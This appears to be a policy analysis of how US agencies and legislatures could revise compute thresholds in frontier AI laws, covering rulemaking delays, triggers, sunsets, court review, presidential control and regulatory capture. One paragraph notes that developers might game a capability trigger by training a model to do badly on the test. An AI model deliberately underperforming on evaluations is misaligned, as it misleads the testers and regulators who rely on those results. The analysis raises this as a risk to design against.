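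OIRA now allows less time to review deregulatory rules than other rules. In October 2025, its acting head cut the maximum review time from 120 days to 28 for deregulatory actions with a factual record, and to 14 for repeals of "facially unlawful" rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. A rule that raised a compute threshold would probably count as deregulatory, but one that lowered it would not. So even if a statute let an official move the threshold either way, the official could narrow the law's scope faster than widen it.

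A major rule, one with a large economic effect, normally must wait another 60 days so that Congress can consider overturning it. The 60 days begin only when the Federal Register has published the rule and both chambers have received paper copies. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that agencies set the effective date too early for 119 of the 462 major rules they issued under President Biden. Congress received some of these rules after their stated effective dates. If an AI regulator made the same mistake in a hurry, a developer could argue that the new threshold was not yet binding.

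### Skipping the comment period

An agency may skip the proposal and comments for good cause, meaning that those steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It then usually issues an interim final rule and collects comments afterwards.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them, or 11%, as interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal. They cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules. Most of the rest relied on another exception, such as the one for military and foreign affairs, or on special permission from Congress. The pandemic accounted for 55 of the 128, and in other years agencies issued between two and ten. Agencies invited comments afterwards on 99% of the interim rules. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons for skipping the proposal were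 good.

A sudden jump in a model's hacking ability could count as an emergency. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for an interim rule on selling advanced AI chips to China, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes. But good cause is less suited to routine updates. Compute thresholds go out of date predictably, so a court might ask why the agency had not started earlier. Congress can remove this doubt by listing in the statute when the agency may act before taking comments.

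A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. Agencies reported no objections to the 12 direct final rules in GAO's sample, 11 of which were Energy Department standards. A change to an AI threshold would almost certainly draw at least one objection, and the agency would then have to withdraw the rule.

### Programs that plan their own revision

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for American programs that revise old rules as knowledge improves. To count as planned adaptation, a program had to commit in advance to reconsidering a policy from scratch and gather new evidence to do so. They started with 32 government initiatives and found that five met this standard. The five cover air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

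Over half of the 32 failed the first test, because the researchers could not confirm that anything had happened or because the changes were minor. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other initiatives produced evidence that nobody used. For example, the federal highway safety agency published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change.

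The EPA's air pollution program is the best precedent for an AI threshold. A 1977 law requires the agency to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. EPA researchers summarize the science, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the standard. For particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, Congress also funded a ten-year research program to inform the coming reviews.

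These reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as the numerical limit. The EPA first regulated the total amount of suspended particles, then particles under 10 micrometers, and later those under 2.5, because studies had linked the smaller particles more strongly to disease. An AI regulator would need to make a similar change if training compute stopped predicting danger.

In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. In aircraft safety, for example, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft in 1974, critics alleged that the manufacturer, the Federal Aviation Administration and the White House had resisted the accident investigators' recommendations. Congress responded by making the investigators' agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, independent. The responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of the board's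 more than 10,000 safety recommendations. McCray and colleagues also found that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed planned adaptation on the agencies.

Even these programs fall short. The EPA has missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued. Reviews of human nutrition standards became irregular when federal funding declined. The survey was small and informal, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. It also did not measure whether the five programs produced better rules than ordinary programs did.

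Two working papers from George Washington University apply similar ideas to new technology. Wegener's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) argues that agencies put great effort into predicting a rule's effects and too little into checking them. It cites a study of 13 EPA rules, which found that in nearly 70% of cases companies complied in a different way than the agency had expected. Wegener proposes that agencies publish a learning plan with each rule, stating what they will measure and when they will review the results. The reviews would be nonbinding, which makes the plan compatible with existing law, but McCray and colleagues' survey suggests that many of them would never happen.

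Wegener also criticizes the air reviews for happening on a fixed schedule rather than when the evidence changes. That would be a serious problem for AI. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 between five-year reviews.

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, Rowell and Wiener (2026) recommend adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. They also advise regulators to prepare for rare, extreme outcomes by working through scenarios, and to expect companies to look for ways around the rules. Both points matter most for designs that fix a response ahead of time.

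### Formulas and triggers

A formula moves the line without any new decision. In American merger law, for example, the size of deal that companies must report to the government changes each year with gross national product. An AI law could similarly divide its compute threshold by three every year:

threshold after t years = 10^26 / 3^t

With this formula, companies could see years ahead where the threshold would be. But the formula depends on a forecast, and estimates of the rate range from twofold to fiftyfold a year. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 avoided the forecast by comparing models with the performance of a 2024 model, but someone still had to judge which models matched it.

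A trigger sets out in advance what will happen if a particular event occurs. Under the Clean Air Act, a region where pollution exceeds a national standard has to meet stricter requirements. An AI law could lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 as soon as government testers found that a model below 10^26 could complete a specified set of hacking tasks. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a trigger that would protect companies from premature regulation by delaying new rules until AI tools could automate compliance with them.

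Lawmakers have to foresee the right event, since a trigger based on hacking would miss other dangers. They can also require so much proof that the trigger never takes effect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that setting the standard of evidence too high can make the evidence harder to gather. For instance, if developers below the threshold do not have to report their test results, the government may not find out that the triggering event has happened.

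### Reviews and expiry dates

A scheduled review requires officials to reconsider the scope but leaves the outcome open, as with the two-year reviews in the July FRONTIER Act. Nearly all of the eight major digital laws the European Union adopted between 2022 and 2024 require periodic reviews, and the AI Act calls for a yearly review of its lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. But most of these laws do not specify what evidence should lead to a change, so a review can easily produce a report without changing the rules.

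A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless someone renews it. An article in Lawfare favors time limits on technology rules because lawmakers tend to act hastily and with too much confidence. Congress already revisits its main farm law about every five years, though McCray and colleagues did not count this as planned adaptation.

In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) want agencies to update digital rules regularly but oppose sunsets, which they think would worsen the paralysis that already slows rulemaking. Their objection is especially strong for a sunset on a whole AI law, because one missed renewal vote would free every model from the law, including any that both parties considered dangerous. A sunset that applies only to an extension of scope is safer, because the original threshold returns when the extension lapses.

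### Acting first and confirming later

A temporary rule lets an agency extend its scope at short notice, but the extension lapses unless the agency confirms it through the full process, as with the temporary bans on new drugs that the Supreme Court upheld in 1991. The public record comes late, and companies have to comply before they have had a proper chance to object. An agency could also get around the time limit by issuing one temporary rule after another, unless the statute forbids renewal without new evidence.

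The European Commission can designate a single model after an alert from its scientific panel. Designating models individually keeps harmless ones out of scope, but if five developers use the same new training method, the Commission has to make five decisions.

A legislature that wants to keep the final decision can have the agency propose a change and then vote on it, as Britain's Parliament does with the Online Safety Act's thresholds. The yearly advice under California's SB 53 is a weaker version of this design. In both cases, the old threshold stays in place if lawmakers do nothing.

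### A hacking model below the threshold

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and government testers confirm that a model trained with 10^25 can hack as well as models that once took 10^26. The estimates below start from that day and assume that no court intervenes. They also rest on these assumptions:

- An agency needs three months to draft an ordinary proposal and one month to draft an urgent measure.
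- White House review of the proposal takes 71 days, the 2007 average, but one month for an emergency rule.
- The agency then takes 175 days to reach a final rule, the Commerce Department's average, and the rule waits 60 days to take effect.
- A temporary rule or a trigger gives companies 30 days' notice, and the test for the trigger takes a month.
- An expert panel takes two months to examine a model, and the agency then decides in one.

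An ordinary rule would therefore take 90 + 71 + 175 + 60 = 396 days, or about 13 months.

| Design | Time until the law covers the model | Who decides | If the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 13 months | The agency | The agency may find out in time to drop the proposal |
| Review every two years, then an ordinary rule | 25 months on average | The agency | The same |
| Yearly advice to a legislature | 18 months on average | The legislature | Lawmakers can ignore the advice |
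| Formula that falls threefold a year | 13 months | Nobody, once the law passes | The threshold falls anyway |
| Trigger | 2 months | Testers, on terms the legislature set | The threshold stays low unless the law provides a way back |
| Interim rule for good cause | 2 months | The agency | The rule stands until the agency replaces it |
| Temporary rule | 2 months | The agency | The rule lapses after 18 months at most |
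| Designation of one model | 3 months | The agency, after a panel's alert | The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months |

The figure for a two-year review combines an average wait of 12 months for the next review with 13 months to make the rule. The figure for yearly advice combines an average wait of six months for the next advice with one year for lawmakers to pass a bill and for it to take effect, assuming they act at the first opportunity.

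The formula's delay comes from a wrong forecast. If the compute needed for hacking actually falls tenfold a year, the dangerous model could appear one year after the law passes, when the threshold has fallen only to 3.3 × 10^25. The formula would not cover the model until the threshold reached 10^25, 13 months after the model appeared and 2.1 years after the law passed. SB 1047's version might have covered the model at once, but it measured general performance, so it could have missed a model that was outstanding only at hacking.

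These figures are optimistic for ordinary rules. At the EPA's average speed, the 13 months would become 24. Even in 13 months, the compute needed for the same hacking ability would fall to about 3 × 10^24 at the threefold rate, so a new threshold of 10^25 would be too high by the time it took effect. An agency that uses the ordinary process should set its threshold based on the compute it expects will be needed when the rule takes effect.

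An 18-month temporary rule gives a fast agency enough time to finish a permanent one. The temporary rule would run from month 2 to month 20, and a permanent rule started on the first day through the ordinary process would be ready in month 13. At the EPA's pace, the temporary rule would expire about four months before the permanent one was ready, and the model would be out of scope during that time.

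A false alarm imposes far more unnecessary duties when the agency lowers the threshold for everyone than when it designates a single model. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have brought in about 30 models even in mid-2025. If the agency let a mistaken temporary rule run for its full 18 months, developers would bear about 540 model-months of unnecessary duties. A mistaken designation would affect one model for perhaps eight months, including two for the reassessment. Designation is therefore the safer response to weak evidence about a single model, and a temporary rule makes more sense when the technique behind the model is likely to spread. None of these designs would let the agency recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

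### Instability, gaming and missed reviews

McCray and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing, because changes disrupt their plans. A statute can limit the disruption by capping how far and how often the threshold moves, or by applying a new threshold only to training runs that start after the change. The second limit would exempt the model that prompted the change, so the regulator would also need the power to designate that model individually.

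*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) objects to special rules for new technology in general, arguing that they are brittle and entrench established companies. Making rules easier to update reduces brittleness but does less to prevent entrenchment, since a large company can follow frequent changes more easily than a startup can. A revenue minimum would probably protect small firms better than a slower process.

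Developers might also game a trigger by training a model to do badly on the test, or by keeping it away from government testers. Officials could game it by choosing tests that give the result they want. Separating the testers from the people who write the rules, as the air pollution and aircraft programs do, makes it harder for officials to do this. If the trigger starts only a temporary rule, a rigged or mistaken result does less lasting damage.

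Missed reviews are the best documented of these problems. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reconsider old ones. Lawsuits eventually forced the EPA to begin some of its air reviews, so a deadline that courts can enforce is more effective than a promise. A legislature can also decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If the old figures stay in force, as they would have under SB 1047, an agency that prefers the existing threshold can simply do nothing. A law could instead lower the threshold by a formula unless the agency publishes a decision to keep it and defends that decision.

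Even a review held on time cannot help much if the law's basic categories stop making sense. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose, such as education or law enforcement. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, models that people use for almost anything did not fit those categories, and the European Parliament pushed for separate rules on general-purpose models. Parliament could do this fairly easily because the Act had not yet passed. An agency with power only to adjust a threshold could not have made that change.

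## Who can correct a regulator that draws the line badly?

Courts, Congress and the president can all undo a scope decision, but courts and Congress are much better at stopping a regulator than at making it act. If a new rule brings a developer into scope, the developer can sue almost at once, but someone who thinks the regulator has missed a dangerous model may have no way to force a decision. The president has the most control, especially since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 that probably ended job protection for the heads of most independent agencies.

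### When a regulator moves the line

A federal court can set aside a scope decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", which mostly means badly reasoned. The judges check that the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained how it led to the decision. They do not decide where they would have drawn the line themselves. The Congressional Research Service notes that this deferential test still applies after the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*.

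Suppose an official who has the power to move a threshold lowers it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations because smaller models have become good at hacking. A developer challenging the change would probably lose if it argued only that 3 × 10^25 was a better number. It would have a better chance if the official had ignored contrary test results that companies submitted during the comment period.

Courts apply the same test when an agency narrows its rules. In 1981 the federal highway safety agency withdrew a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), partly because the agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. Under later cases, an agency may reverse itself if it admits the change, gives good reasons and considers people who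 relied on the old rule.

Companies normally have six years to challenge a threshold in court, and since *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that period starts when the threshold first harms the company that is suing. A developer founded in 2034 could therefore challenge a threshold set in 2028. Congress can set stricter limits, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which generally gives challengers 60 days, sends challenges to national rules to one appeals court, and allows only objections that someone raised during the comment period.

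### When a regulator does nothing

A refusal to widen the scope is much harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An agency must choose how to use its limited resources, and judges have little basis for second-guessing that choice unless the statute provides one.

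Refusing to make a rule is different from refusing to enforce one, because anyone can petition a federal agency for a rule and courts can review a denial, though very leniently. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best-known case in which the petitioners won. Environmental groups had asked the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused in 2003, partly because it preferred other climate policies. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the EPA had to base its answer on the statute's test of whether the gases endangered the public. The EPA found that they did in December 2009, ten years after the petition.

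| The regulator's decision | Likely challenger | What a court would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the threshold | A newly covered developer | Review the reasons |
| Raises the threshold | Someone the released models could harm | Review the reasons, if the challenger can show an injury |
| Rejects a petition to lower the threshold | The petitioner | Review the reasons very leniently, if the petitioner can show an injury |
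| Ignores a covered developer's violation | Someone the violation harms | Usually refuse to review the decision |

The requirement to show an injury is a serious obstacle. A federal court hears a case only if the challenger faces a concrete harm that the court could reduce. A newly covered developer can cite its compliance costs, but a citizen who fears that an unregulated model will help terrorists can cite only a harm that might happen. Massachusetts met the requirement because rising seas were eroding its coast and the Court gave special weight to its position as a state, so a state might also be the best challenger in an AI case.

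A regulator can also keep companies within its scope by refusing to reconsider an existing line. The EPA rejected petitions to reconsider its greenhouse gas finding in 2010 and 2022, and an appeals court upheld the first of those denials. But a company that wants to leave the law's scope has at least had a chance to sue when the line was drawn, while someone who wants a model added may never get a decision to challenge.

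Congress can make an agency's inaction easier to challenge by setting a clear deadline for a decision, which courts can enforce. A challenge can still be slow if the duty is in dispute. Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* describes a pending case in which two environmental groups accuse the EPA of refusing for 25 years to set standards for every type of incinerator.

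Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could have challenged the Under Secretary's refusal to raise a threshold, but nobody could have challenged a refusal to lower one, because the Under Secretary would only have had the power to raise them.

### Congress can overturn a rule, if the president agrees

Congress used to keep control of delegated powers with a legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel an agency's decision without the president. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), when nearly 200 statutory provisions contained such vetoes, according to Justice Byron White's dissent. The House of Representatives had voted to reverse immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.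 A US AI law therefore cannot give the House the European Parliament's power to block a new threshold by itself.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to overturn an agency's rule by law. Agencies must send their rules to both houses, which can pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority, and senators cannot filibuster it. The president can veto the resolution. If it becomes law, the rule is void, and the agency cannot issue a similar one without new permission from Congress.

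Presidents seldom agree to overturn their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act works mainly after the White House changes parties. Congress and the president used it only 20 times before 2025. Trump signed 22 more resolutions in 2025, bringing his total to 38 of the 42 ever enacted, according to Ballotpedia News' *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). Presidents have vetoed another 17, including 11 vetoed by Joe Biden, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* still put the current Congress's total at 22 in April 2026.

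Congress has also used the Act against actions that agencies never treated as rules. E&E News' *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* reports that the Trump administration submitted Biden-era decisions to Congress as rules so that lawmakers could overturn them. A later administration might do the same with guidance that an AI regulator used to change its scope. But the Act does not cover orders about a single company, so Congress could not use it against the designation of one model. Congress also could not use it to make a regulator act when it refuses to.

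The ban on similar rules could cause particular trouble for a compute threshold. If Congress disapproved a rule lowering the threshold to 10^25, it would be unclear whether the agency could later choose 3 × 10^25, or return to 10^25 after new evidence of danger. An official might leave the threshold alone rather than risk a disapproval that could limit the agency's later choices.

Congress could instead require its approval before a scope change takes effect. *Chadha* allows this, as long as both houses pass the approval and the president signs it. The REINS Act, a bill the House first passed in 2011, would require such approval for all major rules. Under the current Act, a rule usually survives if the House, the Senate or the president declines to overturn it, whereas any one of them could block a rule that needed approval by doing nothing.

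A general approval requirement would reduce the regulator's power over its scope to little more than a right to propose changes. Congress could limit this problem by requiring approval only for large changes, such as moving a threshold by more than a factor of ten. It can also control the regulator through the budget, for example by barring it from spending money on lowering a threshold in a given year.

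### Whose discretion is it?

For most of the past century, Congress could shield a regulator from the president by putting it under a commission whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without claiming any such reason.

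On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled the 1935 decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority treated writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power. The majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives that power to the president, the president must be able to fire the people who use it. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI commission that set binding thresholds could not rely on such a history.

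The White House's February 2025 order, which made independent agencies submit their rules for review, also bound their staff to the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. An agency lawyer who thinks "frontier model" includes distilled models can no longer take that position officially if the attorney general disagrees.

The president therefore largely controls how a federal regulator uses its discretion over scope. The ruling changes little for the main AI bills of late 2026, which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, but it removes the main reason to create an independent commission. The Court did not settle whether a president can directly fire an official whom a department head appoints, such as the Under Secretary in the July FRONTIER Act. In practice, the president could tell the commerce secretary to fire the official, and fire the secretary for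 refusing.

The president still has to work within the statute. If the statute lets an official only raise the threshold, the White House could not have that official lower it. A court could also strike down a change made without a proper proposal or adequate reasons. The president has no authority over California's Department of Technology.

Congress can make a commission harder to steer without protecting its members' jobs. It could, for instance, require four of five votes to change a threshold. Since the president's party usually gets three seats, at least one member from the other party would have to agree. Such a rule would have blocked the FCC's last three party-line decisions on broadband. But if a president left the other party's seats empty, the commission couldn't change the threshold, even in an emergency.

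Congress would also find it hard to take a scope power back. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced the president's own regulatory power. Congress might then need two-thirds of both houses to withdraw a power it had granted by simple majority.

### The EPA gives up its authority over greenhouse gases

An administration can use its control over a regulator's scope to withdraw from a field, as the EPA's reversal on greenhouse gases shows. Most objections to scope powers are about the opposite risk, that the regulator will reach too far.

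The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to air pollution that endangers health or welfare. In its 2009 "endangerment finding", the EPA made this judgment about six greenhouse gases, which brought them into the scope of the vehicle rules. The EPA proposed to rescind the finding in July 2025. On February 12, 2026, it signed the final rule and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

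EPA concluded in its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that Congress had given it power only over pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, citing *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine. It also argued that regulation was futile because even eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would barely change global temperatures. EPA dropped an earlier proposal to rely on doubts about climate science, but *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, points out that the futility argument still depends on a scientific judgment that these emissions are too small to matter.

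The EPA also called a new administration's election "an independent and sufficient basis" for reconsidering how it reads the law. On that view, any scope decision that rests on an agency's reading of the law is open to revision after each presidential election.

Health and environmental groups sued on the day the rule was published. Twenty-four states followed in March, while West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join the case on the EPA's side. Challengers also petitioned the EPA to reconsider, objecting that it had relied on modeling the public had no chance to comment on. In late July, some of them asked the court to delay the main written arguments until the EPA answered, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the case was still pending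 on November 19.

The withdrawal took effect on April 20, so the vehicle standards had been gone for seven months by then. A similar delay could matter more in AI. If a regulator removed a dangerous model from its scope and the developer published the weights, a court ruling against the regulator months later could not recall them.

The EPA's choice of argument could also make its withdrawal permanent. If it had decided only that regulation was bad policy, the next administration could have reversed that decision. But Harvard EELP notes that if the courts agree that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, future administrations will not be able to regulate them under the Act. An AI regulator that wanted to bind its successors could make the same kind of argument about any unclear term in its statute.

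A threshold that Congress writes into the law is safer from this kind of withdrawal, although an agency can still decline to enforce it. If Congress lets an official raise the threshold, it can set a maximum so that the official cannot exempt every model. It could also borrow the EU's condition that removing a use from the high-risk list must not reduce overall protection.

### What the industry knows

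A regulator can draw the line badly because it depends on the companies it regulates for information and staff. A developer knows far better than any outsider how much compute it used and what its unreleased models can do. The July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary no subpoena power to check what developers reported. Many of the people qualified to work for the regulator already work for those developers, or could earn much more by joining them.

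Economists say a regulator is captured when it comes to serve an industry instead of the public. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Capture could therefore move an AI threshold in either direction. Large developers might want a higher threshold that exempted some of their own models, or a lower one that burdened startups.

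The evidence shows that businesses have more influence than other groups, but it is less clear that they misuse it. In 2006 Jason and Susan Yackee published a study of nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules, most of which had attracted little public attention. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do so for other groups. This could be capture, but companies may also have pointed out real mistakes that only they could notice.

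The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later concluded that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest that endangered passengers. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it let developers run the tests that decide whether their own models are in scope.

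Outsiders can notice industry influence more easily when a regulator publishes its reasons. If it must publish the evidence behind a new threshold and record its meetings with companies, a rival developer or a university laboratory can check whether the threshold follows from the evidence. Developers' own data may have to stay confidential, so someone outside the regulator needs permission to see it.

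An expert panel could correct the regulator, but officials can choose its members to get the advice they want. In 2025 the Energy Department recruited five outside scientists to challenge mainstream climate research, and the EPA used their report in its proposal to rescind the endangerment finding. A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the panel had broken legal requirements for open meetings, public records and balanced membership. The ruling came too late to affect the proposal, but the EPA did not use the scientific argument in its final rule.

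A panel also needs a basis in statute to survive a change of government. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacking incidents, existed only under an executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress created, has lasted since the 1960s, but its members may now be easier for a president to fire.

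GAO has the advantage of belonging to Congress, so the president cannot fire its head. The July FRONTIER Act would have required GAO to report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the developers they audit. Congress could also ask it to compare each scope decision with the confidential test results. GAO could not change the threshold, but its findings would give Congress and the courts evidence that did not come from the regulator or the industry.
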